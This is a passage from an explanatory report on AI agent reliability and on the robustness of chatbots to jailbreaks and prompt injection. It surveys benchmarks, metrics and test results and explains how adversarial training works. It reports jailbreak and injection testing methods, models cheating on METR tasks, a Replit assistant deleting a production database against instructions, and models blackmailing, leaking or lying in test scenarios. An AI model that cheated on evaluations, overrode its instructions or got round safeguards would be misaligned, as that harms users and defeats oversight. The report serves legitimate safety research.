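| Predictability | Calibration | Whether average confidence matches the success rate | 0.49 | 0.85 |
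| Predictability | Discrimination | How often a success gets higher confidence than a failure | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Predictability | Brier score | How close each confidence rating is to the actual outcome | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a broken rule | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Safety | Harm | How mild the violations are when they occur | 0.57 | 0.65 |

The team designed most of these metrics so that an agent cannot score well just by being accurate. For each task, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five attempts or fails in all five, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. The robustness metrics are ratios, so an agent whose accuracy falls from 80 to 72 per cent after rewording gets the same 0.9 as one whose accuracy falls from 20 to 18 per cent.

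The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide catastrophic actions by an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team suggests that larger models know more ways to solve a problem, so their attempts vary more.

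Calibration was a clear exception. Early models were often very overconfident, and recent ones, especially Claude models, estimate their overall success rate much better. But they have not become as good at telling which tasks they will fail. This ability, called discrimination, generally improved on τ-bench, although most models' confidence was still almost useless for identifying failures. On GAIA it stagnated, and some of the newest models got worse. The most accurate agent in Princeton's tracker, with 80 per cent accuracy, has a discrimination score of 0.54, while random confidence ratings would score about 0.5.

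### Whether the result depends on the metrics

The Princeton team corrected two serious problems after releasing its first version. The original formula for outcome consistency gave every task with mixed results a zero, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored the same as one that succeeded three times. Some agents could also find GAIA's answers, in a file the testing software had left accessible or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. The general trend remained after the team made these corrections and added newer models.

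A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of research, praised the first version of the study but raised several objections. Weighting the metrics equally may not suit every use, since a bank should care more about broken rules than about variable running costs. Both benchmarks are general-purpose, so their results may have little bearing on medicine or law. The metrics might also overlap, in which case the overall score would count the same property twice.

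The tracker's scores support the worry that accuracy and reliability overlap. Across the 15 agents, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92. About three-quarters of the difference in overall reliability between the groups in the table comes from the Brier score, which depends heavily on accuracy. An agent that always claimed 90 per cent confidence would have a Brier score of 0.35 if it were right 20 per cent of the time and 0.83 if it were right 80 per cent of the time, even if it were no better at judging when it was likely to be wrong.

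This flaw makes reliability look more closely tied to accuracy than it may be. Without the Brier score, the average of consistency and robustness is about 0.83 for the least accurate agents and 0.88 for the most accurate. The difference is small partly because even weak agents score close to 1 when their tools fail, which leaves stronger agents little room to do better. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this and want benchmarks with harsher disruptions. But agents had plenty of room to improve on rewording, discrimination and the order of actions, and the stronger ones did only slightly better on these.

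The reviewer also doubted that an agent's own confidence rating is a good measure of the information it has. Rabanser and colleagues reply that ordinary users of commercial models have no practical alternative, because companies do not let them inspect the models' internals. That is a good reason to test self-reported confidence, but a better method might still show that models contain more information about their likely failures than their ratings reflect.

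In an appendix, the team answers the broader objection that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. They agree that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from perfect. Two agents with 80 per cent accuracy can be very different to work with. If an agent always fails on the same fifth of tasks, its owner can route those tasks to a person, which isn't possible when the failures fall on a different fifth each time. The team also accepts that consistency is sometimes undesirable. For example, a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every day would be of little use, even though it would score highly on consistency.

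The definition of reliability matters more than any of these objections. Zhao uses the engineering definition, which is the probability of service without failure. By that definition, an agent whose accuracy rises from 29 to 78 per cent has become much more reliable, because it fails on 22 tasks in 100 instead of 71. Rabanser and colleagues chose not to use that definition for agents, because nobody has agreed what counts as a failure, which tasks agents will face or under what conditions. Their finding is therefore mostly about the pattern of failures. Agents fail much less often than they did two years ago, but it is still hard to predict which attempt will fail.

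### METR's 50 and 80 per cent horizons

METR's time horizons give a second comparison of best and dependable performance, on software tasks. A large ratio between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons means that success declines gradually as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. The ratios in the last column are calculated from those values.

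| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4) | 49 min (21–105) | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6) | 66 min (32–132) | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) | 70 min (27–170) | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6) | 90 min (52–159) | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8) | 54 min (24–109) | 6.3 |
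| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Apr 2026 | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 h (1.6–6.7) | 5.6 |

The ratio shows no clear trend. A commenter on *METR time horizons now 10x year* wondered why the two horizons seemed to be diverging after years of moving together, and the ratio for Opus 4.6 does stand out. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, from the same month, has the lowest ratio in the table, and Mythos Preview's is close to that of Opus 4.5.

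A few failures on easy tasks may explain much of Opus 4.6's high ratio of 50 per cent to 80 per cent horizon. The curve that METR fits to each model's results assumes almost certain success on very short tasks, so an occasional failure there flattens the whole curve and raises the ratio. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculates the horizons as if Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50 per cent horizon falls from 12 hours to nine and the 80 per cent horizon almost doubles to just over two hours, which would cut the ratio from about ten to less than five. The paper also reports that a single slope for all models predicted unseen results better than a separate slope for each. With a single slope, every model has the same ratio, so the data give little reason to believe that the ratio is rising or falling.

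Cheating makes results on the longest tasks harder to interpret. According to Metavert, METR reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16 per cent of them illegitimate. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much that its 50 per cent time horizon could be 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how one counts the runs in which it cheated. METR considered none of the figures robust.

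Progress on any particular task can still be fast when the ratio is constant. In METR's model, the chance of success on a task of length t is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50 per cent horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with length. The ratio of the 50 per cent horizon to the 80 per cent horizon is 4^(1/β), so a ratio of six means that β is about 0.77. If the ratio stays at six while both horizons double every four months, the horizons grow eightfold in a year, and the odds of success on a task of fixed length grow about fivefold (8^0.77). The table shows the progress of a hypothetical model family on tasks that take a person one hour.

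| Year | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on a one-hour task | Five successes in a row, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 h | 10 min | 50% | 3% |
| 1 | 8 h | 1 h 20 min | 83% | 40% |
| 2 | 64 h | 10 h 40 min | 96% | 82% |
| 3 | 512 h | 85 h | 99.2% | 96% |

Reliability also seems to have improved between November 2025 and April 2026, even though the ratio hardly changed. The fitted curves for Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview imply that the failure rate on one-hour tasks fell from about 23 to 9 per cent.

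The statistical model is less trustworthy at very high success rates. If the odds of success kept growing fivefold each year, each further "nine" of reliability would take about 17 months. But METR's analyst notes that AI models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and tried a version of the curve that caps success at 99.5 per cent. The cap was a rough choice, based on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. Under such a cap, longer horizons alone would never bring an AI model to 99.9 per cent. Developers would have to find and remove the cause of the trivial failures.

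Agents also do much worse on real work than on METR's tasks. Naam calculates that they reach 80 per cent success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Part of the difference arises because METR's task times are for skilled newcomers to a project, and Naam mentions estimates that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Real work is also messier than a benchmark. Even so, the estimated success rate on OpenAI's own two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from a low level between March and October, so reliability at a fixed task length has been improving there too.

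### Rare and serious failures

An 80 per cent horizon is far too lenient for tasks where one failure could be disastrous, and a few repeated runs will usually miss a rare fault. Rabanser and colleagues ran each agent on 26 τ-bench tasks five times each under normal conditions, for a total of 130 runs. Even 130 independent runs without a severe failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The team says the strictest level of one industrial safety standard requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below one in 100,000.

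Extra runs of the same 26 tasks would not fill that gap, because they would still cover only 26 situations. For example, an agent might refund a group booking twice whenever one passenger has already cancelled. Repeated runs could reveal this fault only if one of the tasks included such a booking, and in that case the first run would probably reveal it and the next four would only confirm it.

Recent models broke far fewer of τ-bench's rules than older ones, and severe violations were rare. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. But quite different agents can get similar safety scores, because the score multiplies the frequency of violations by their average severity, counting a low-severity violation as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4 per cent of tasks scores 0.99, as does one that commits a high-severity violation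 in 1 per cent. GPT-4o assigns the severity ratings, and the PREreview reviewer points out that nobody has fully established how reliable its ratings are.

METR's tasks are even less suited to studying serious failures. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR itself acknowledges very few of them are "punishing". An agent that makes a mistake can usually try another approach, and METR will still count the run as a success. Mistakes on a live system can do much more harm. In 2025, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database despite instructions not to.

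Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could have revealed that weakness before release, for example by testing whether the agent still obeyed the ban when users reworded their requests. But they matched the metrics to incidents that had already happened, which is much easier than predicting them. A more convincing test would be to publish warnings about new agents at release, then count how many came true and how many serious incidents had no warning.

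## Tests of resistance to attack, from image classifiers to chatbots

Princeton's tests of AI agents left out deliberate attacks. Researchers were measuring resistance to such attacks years before ChatGPT, and the longest record is for image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture.

### Image classifiers

In December 2013 Christian Szegedy of Google and six colleagues reported that they could make a good image classifier mislabel a picture by altering it so slightly that people saw no difference. Many of these altered pictures, called adversarial examples, also fooled classifiers trained on different images. One of the six colleagues, Ilya Sutskever, later co-led OpenAI's superalignment team.

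Researchers soon proposed many defences, but others broke most of the ones they examined. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. The following year, with Anish Athalye, they examined nine defences from papers just accepted at a leading machine-learning conference, and broke six completely and a seventh partly. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two others defeated 13 more, even though the designers had tried to test them against attackers who understood how the defences worked.

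These designers had not attacked their own defences hard enough. A measured robustness score is an upper limit on how well a system would do against the best possible attack, because a better attack may later lower it. Capability scores tend to be underestimates, because models often do better once they are given better tools or instructions. Comparing the two soon after a model's release therefore tends to make robustness look closer to capability than it is.

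Adversarial training, in which developers attack a classifier while it is learning and teach it the right answers, has lasted better than most defences. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that began in 2020, tests these classifiers with a standard set of strong attacks. One of its rankings uses CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test images, each 32 pixels square, showing ten kinds of object, such as cats and lorries. The attacker may change each colour value of each pixel by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3 per cent. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under every attack in the set. The table gives accuracy figures, in per cent, for three classifiers that held the record.

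| Year | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 66.6 | 92.2 |
| 2023 | 70.7 | 93.3 |
| 2024 | 73.7 | 93.7 |

The share of images on which an attacker could succeed fell from 33.4 to 26.3 per cent in about three years, a reduction of roughly a fifth. Ordinary classifiers, which have no protection against attack, had passed 99 per cent accuracy on unaltered images by 2021, so robust classifiers were also several points less accurate in normal use. Hypermind forecasters expected accuracy under attack to reach 70.4 per cent by June 2022, and it did so about seven months later.

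Perfect robust accuracy is probably the wrong target. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, who set the 2024 record, estimated that people would get only about 90 per cent of the attacked images right, because some attacks alter what a tiny picture shows. By 2024, researchers had closed about 30 per cent of the gap to that level that remained in 2021. Bartoldson's team expected further gains from larger models and more data to be slow and very expensive.

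CIFAR-10 has an advantage over most later tests because it measures the trained model alone, with no filter to catch wrong labels and nobody to ban attackers. But no company loses money when a classifier mislabels a CIFAR-10 image, so slow progress on this benchmark may partly reflect low spending on it.

### How long experts need to break a chatbot

Language models have no equivalent of the 3 per cent limit, because an attacker can type anything. Testers often measure how long it takes to find an attack that works. They are most interested in universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, so the attacker doesn't have to start again with each one.

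The first official results came in May 2024, when the UK government's AI Safety Institute described every language model it had tested as "highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks", according to Cybersecurity Dive. Some models gave harmful answers even when nobody tried to bypass their safeguards.

The UK AI Safety Institute, which the government later renamed the AI Security Institute, had studied more than 30 leading systems by the end of 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that its researchers found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards they tested. The jailbroken models answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

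However, attacks required much more work than before. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that got one leading model to answer questions about biological misuse. Getting such answers from another, released six months later, took over seven hours and required a new attack. The institute expected a novice would have needed far longer.

Davies (2025), who heads the team that does this work, gives two more comparisons in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. The table shows them beside the 40-fold increase.

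| What differs | Quicker to break | Slower to break | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| Type of request, same model | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | 5 hours (biological misuse) | 30 |
| Developer, recent models | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |

The 40-fold increase comes from one pair of models, which the institute does not name. Because recent models from different developers can differ tenfold, some of the increase may come from comparing a company that had invested little in safeguards with one that had invested a lot. The ten-minute result was quick partly because the testers already knew a working attack. Davies calls time a rough measure and says his team is working on better ones.

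The result of an attack test depends nearly as much on the request as on the model. A company can accurately report that its model withstood hours of expert attack on biological weapons, even if social media users get the same model to produce something vile within a day. Developers have concentrated their defences on a few subjects where misuse could kill many people. Biology is also easier to defend than most subjects because fewer people have innocent reasons to ask the dangerous questions.

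More capable models have not been reliably harder to break. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan. The relationship had an R² of 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. Davies recalls that some people had expected smarter models to detect manipulation and refuse. More capable models did tend to be slightly more robust, but the effect was tiny compared with the 40-fold difference, which he attributes to deliberate investment.

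A comparison across developers cannot show what would happen if one company made its model more capable while putting the same effort into safeguards. But it does suggest that customers should not treat a high capability score as a sign of security. In a more recent example, the security vendor F5 ranks GLM-5.2 fourth of 31 models for capability and 24th for security. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download and run it.

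Later results do not clearly show that the expert hours needed to find a jailbreak have kept rising. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software does most of the searching, expert hours become a less useful measure of how hard an attack is.

The institute's researchers then spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder, it worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. For the next model, GPT-5.6, the testers found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round before launch, some within hours, according to the security firm Penligent's account of OpenAI's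 safety report. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

The six hours for GPT-5.5 is slightly less than the seven that the better-defended model of 2025 withstood. But that earlier result concerned biology, and Davies had reported that breaking through the protections in other categories could take only about ten minutes. The GPT-5.5 result suggests that at least one developer had extended serious protection from biology to cyberattacks. We cannot tell from it whether the protection for biology had become stronger.

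### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures the cost of an attack in dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of four leading models in July 2026. The researchers built attacks from 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, and tested each model against 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts. The harmful requests fell into five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75 per cent of the requests in at least one domain.

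| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Expert guidance made attacks on the two weaker models much more successful. On Grok 4.5, 6 per cent of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77 per cent of the expert-guided ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2 and 46 per cent. The experts mostly exploited the same weak points that the random search had found. They had not tailored their attacks to any one model, so an attacker who did could probably do better.

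*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a lower limit of $14,200 for the two stronger models. This limit depends on how long FAR.AI searched as well as on how secure the models are, so a longer search that also found nothing would raise it. If none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, so someone who ran several thousand might find one that works.

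FAR.AI also excluded the more powerful methods that adjust an attack in response to the target's behaviour. Its tests found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5 either, though the UK institute broke that model in six hours. GPT-5.6 Sol could also be broken, despite its clean result. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he had no reason to play down its result.

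Timm and colleagues call their test a minimum standard. A model that fails it is vulnerable to attacks that other developers already know how to stop, and a model that passes may still fall to a skilled attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that existing methods could fix all the weaknesses it found, and that security today is "a choice, not a limit of technology". The two models that passed are good evidence of this for cheap attacks, but weak evidence that developers could choose to stop the UK institute's experts, who have kept finding attacks that work.

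A newer model is not always a safer one. FAR.AI's experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, however, Grok 4.5 had a similar number or more, and random search found more universal jailbreaks overall in the newer model. Testing only biology would have suggested that xAI had made great progress.

### What filters add to the model

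Most leading chatbots have several layers of protection. The model is trained to refuse certain requests, and separate programs called classifiers look for dangerous questions or answers and block them. Anthropic describes the classifiers for Claude Fable 5 as AI systems that accompany the model. OpenAI also looks for signs of misuse after the conversation and acts against the people responsible.

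OpenAI has published two figures that help to separate the model's own resistance to attack from that of the rest of the system. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent of requests and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol is the model in which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks. OpenAI and FAR.AI used different attacks, so their results are not directly comparable. But since GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 41 per cent of the requests in OpenAI's tests, its filters were probably responsible for much of its success in FAR.AI's.

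Suppose a filter blocks 99 per cent of the harmful answers that get past GPT-5.6 Sol's own refusals. Only about 0.4 per cent of the requests in OpenAI's test would then succeed, compared with 8.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra without a filter. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because attackers would look for requests that both the model and the filter miss, but they would still have to get past both at once.

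Filters can also use information that the model lacks. A system that monitors accounts can detect that someone asking for half of a weapon design asked for the other half yesterday, while a model given only the current message cannot. Developers can change a filter without retraining the model, which helps them respond quickly when someone reports a new jailbreak. A filter that checks answers can catch a dangerous one regardless of how the attacker got the model to write it.

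But developers often design a filter for one subject, such as biological weapons, and it gives little protection elsewhere. A filter that is too strict blocks legitimate work, especially in cybersecurity, where defenders and criminals ask many of the same questions. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filters and cheaply remove its trained refusals. Davies's team found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

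For claims about built-in ethics, the improvement in GPT-6 Astra's refusals is more relevant than FAR.AI's leaderboard because it is a fast improvement in the model itself. The share of jailbreak requests Astra failed to refuse was about a fifth of its predecessor's, and OpenAI credits new training methods aimed at robustness. However, this result comes from OpenAI's own tests, and refusing to help with a cyberattack is a narrow part of ethical behaviour. A company could train a model to refuse such requests very reliably without making it any more honest.

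The next release partly reversed the trend. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying it had observed "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in both models and had adjusted the point at which they refuse high-risk requests. Zvi considers the problem only partly mitigated. Training that makes a model more capable can evidently weaken its refusals, so developers need to retest robustness with every release.

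### Instructions hidden in web pages and emails

Agents also face prompt injection, in which a web page or email carries malicious instructions. The user may have done nothing wrong and may never see the page or email.

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan (2026) launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 benchmarks that includes prompt injection. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports how often an attacker compromised each model within 15 attacks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, at 2.3 and 2.5 per cent, and Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model, did worst at 94.3 per cent. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

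The measured success rate depends on the limit of 15 attacks. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a rate of 2.3 per cent within 15 attempts would mean that about one attempt in 650 succeeds. An attacker who could make 1,500 attempts would then succeed about 90 per cent of the time. Some tasks may resist every attack, so the true figure could be much lower. But attackers can plant instructions on thousands of web pages at little expense, and only a few of the agents that visit need to obey.

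Google's results are another reason not to treat robustness as a single property. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the easiest models to jailbreak in July, but Google's newest models were the hardest to compromise by prompt injection in December. Google may have greatly improved its safeguards between the two generations, or it may have worked harder on injection than on jailbreaks. FAR.AI would need to run its July tests on Gemini 4 to find out.

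Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI companies, but says it pays for its public ones itself and controls what it publishes. It developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose model came last on prompt injection, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. The tracker also found that models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warned that attackers are becoming more sophisticated, so a rate of 2.3 per cent may not last even if the model stays the same.

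### Deciding which jailbreaks matter

A simple count of jailbreaks gives the same weight to one that produces rude jokes as to one that helps someone attack a power station. Developers usually grade severity themselves, often by rules they don't publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that this arrangement gives developers a reason to play down the worst findings. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

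Disagreements about how severe a jailbreak is can have large consequences. In June 2026, days after Claude Fable 5 launched, the US government shut off access to it because of an alleged jailbreak, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe as a narrow one for cyberattacks. Anthropic later restored the model and published an early draft of a severity scale developed with several other companies.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has since proposed a common scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes its four components, each scored from 0 to 3.

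| Component | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | How much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools and models |
| Capability scope | How many different kinds of cyberattack it works for |
| Ease of deployment | How easily an attacker can put it to use |
| Ease of discovery | How easily someone else could find it |

The first two components measure severity, and the last two measure likelihood. Together they produce a rating from low to critical, but the capability gain limits how much the other scores can change it. A jailbreak that helps someone knock a website offline would score zero for capability gain if criminals can already buy the same service more easily. A jailbreak that gives the attacker nearly everything the model could do without safeguards would score three.

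This approach makes it easier to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but harder to measure progress over time. The comparison with existing tools changes as those tools improve, so the same jailbreak could score three in 2026 and zero in 2028 without anyone having fixed it. A fall in the number of critical jailbreaks might mean safeguards had improved, or only that dangerous help had become available elsewhere. To track a trend, researchers will still need to record the hours or dollars each attack took. The Forum is accepting comments on version 1.0 until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then.

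### "Every system still breaks" and "the best systems cost far more to break"

Both statements are accurate, and they often describe the same test. The first uses "solved" in its strictest sense, so a single successful jailbreak shows that the problem remains. The evidence for this statement is strong. MLCommons tested 39 models, and all of them did worse under jailbreak attack than on their ordinary safety ratings. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, tested 15 models and found that attacks over several turns of conversation could succeed against all of them, although the success rate against the most resistant model was only about 8 per cent.

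By this standard, though, a model that falls in ten minutes to an attack from an internet forum is no worse than one that holds out against a team of specialists for a working day. Because the only possible results are "broken" and "not yet broken", the standard also misses any improvement short of perfection. Image classifiers would have failed it every year since 2013, even while their robust accuracy was rising.

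The second statement uses "solved" in the economic sense, meaning that an attack costs more than it is worth. The best developers have made substantial progress toward this in about two years, but whether they have achieved it depends on the attacker. Seven hours of work would deter many people who lack the skill to do it, and anyone who spends those hours sending forbidden requests also risks having their account closed. An expert charging $200 an hour, though, would do the work for $1,400, which is very little to a government or a criminal gang.

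It also depends on which other models the attacker can use. If Claude refuses to help with a cyberattack and Grok is capable enough, the attacker can pay Grok's $58, however much Anthropic has spent on its safeguards. The price of getting such help from any available model has therefore risen much less than the price of getting it from the best-defended models. This argument is weaker when only the best-defended models have a dangerous ability, because the attacker can't switch to a less-defended one.

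That situation usually doesn't last. The UK institute put the capability gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones at four to eight months, and F5 cites a more recent Epoch AI estimate of about four. Strong safeguards on the leading models can give hospitals, software companies and governments those months to prepare. The institute calls this period an "adaptation buffer". Once an open-weight model catches up, attackers can remove its safeguards, so it no longer matters how hard the leading models are to jailbreak.

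Robustness has improved on either reading. Where developers invested heavily, the effort needed to break a chatbot rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart, faster than almost any capability trend over the same period. But robustness has improved much less evenly than capability, because each company decides, subject by subject, whether to pay for it. Much of the improvement also comes from filters that would not improve a model's judgement in a situation their designers had not foreseen. Developers could show much more clearly how much the filters contribute by publishing results for each model with its filters on and off, using the same attacks and amount of effort.

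## Why robustness might improve more slowly than capability

Chatbots have become much harder to jailbreak where developers invested heavily, so low spending may be one reason that robustness lags behind capability. There are probably others. Behaving well in the worst case may be inherently harder than behaving well on average, and attackers adapt to each new defence. Developers also can't check moral judgements automatically, as they can proofs and programs, so useful feedback is harder to get. The gap could close within a few years if the main cause is low spending or poor feedback, but it will probably last if the cause is adaptive attackers or the difficulty of worst-case good behaviour.

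### Safety scores that rise with capability

Some safety properties seem to improve along with capability, so they show no gap to explain. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each of 26 chat models, then checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety test matched their ranking on capability. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, and −100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other. In the table, a positive figure means more capable models tended to be safer.

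| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Jailbreaks (three sets) | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −28% to −43% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text adventure games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

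Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks rose with capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, report better scores on these benchmarks and present them as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing" and recommend that safety researchers concentrate on the problems that making models larger will not solve on its own.

For built-in ethics, the most important contrast is that more capable models did better on ETHICS, which tests whether they recognise wrongdoing, but no better on MACHIAVELLI, which tests whether they avoid it. The evidence about avoidance is fairly weak, because MACHIAVELLI scores hardly differed between models and a ranking can exaggerate tiny differences.

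The study also supports a criticism of Princeton's reliability score for AI agents, which uses the Brier score as a component. Across language models, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 95.5 per cent, compared with 20.1 per cent for a measure of calibration alone.

Later studies mostly agree that capability is a poor predictor of good behaviour. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest when pressed to lie. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. The more capable models completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60), were hardly better at resisting jailbreaks (0.08), and were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). In those scenarios, the rate of misbehaviour ranged from 1 per cent of decisions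 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 85 per cent for Mistral-Large. When Wang and colleagues added about 20 more models, the correlation for jailbreaks rose to 0.34 and the correlation for blackmail and leaks weakened to −0.16. With so few models, those changes may be due to chance.

### Worst-case goals are harder to meet

Ordinary training looks for the model that makes the smallest errors on average. Adversarial training looks for the model that makes the smallest errors after an attacker has done their worst to each example. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the two goals in nearly the same form:

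- Ordinary training: minimise over θ the average of L(θ, x, y).
- Adversarial training: minimise over θ the average of [the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)].

Here x is an input, such as a picture, and y is its correct label. The numbers that training adjusts are θ, and the loss L measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker chooses a change δ from a set S of permitted changes and adds it to the input.

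Finding the extra maximum takes a lot of computation, because before each adjustment the developer has to search for the most damaging change to every example. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that this search usually takes ten steps and makes training require about nine times as much computation. Mądry and colleagues also found that a network needs to be considerably larger to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary pictures. Their best network classified 46 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack, and they concluded that secure networks were "within reach". Seven years later, the record was 73.7 per cent.

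Robust learning can also need far more data than ordinary learning. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial problem with two classes, where each example is a list of d numbers scattered around its class's average. They set the scatter so that one training example was enough to classify new examples with 99 per cent accuracy. They proved that if an attacker can shift every number by a small fixed amount, any learning method needs roughly √d examples. For a CIFAR-10 image, which consists of 3,072 numbers, √d is about 55. Real images don't follow this pattern, so 55 only roughly indicates how large the difference could be.

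In the same team's experiments on CIFAR-10, a network learned to classify every training image correctly even under attack. On new images, it was right about 87 per cent of the time without an attack and 47 per cent with one. The robustness it learned on the training images did not fully carry over to new ones.

The need for extra data probably makes robustness harder to achieve but doesn't rule it out. Schmidt and colleagues also found that for nearly black-and-white images, a simple rounding step removes most of this need. Zhai, Cai and colleagues pointed out in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) that a model can learn to give the same answer before and after an attack without being told the right answer, so unlabelled images can supply much of the missing data. Bartoldson and colleagues set the 2024 record with 500 million training images, most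 of them computer-generated.

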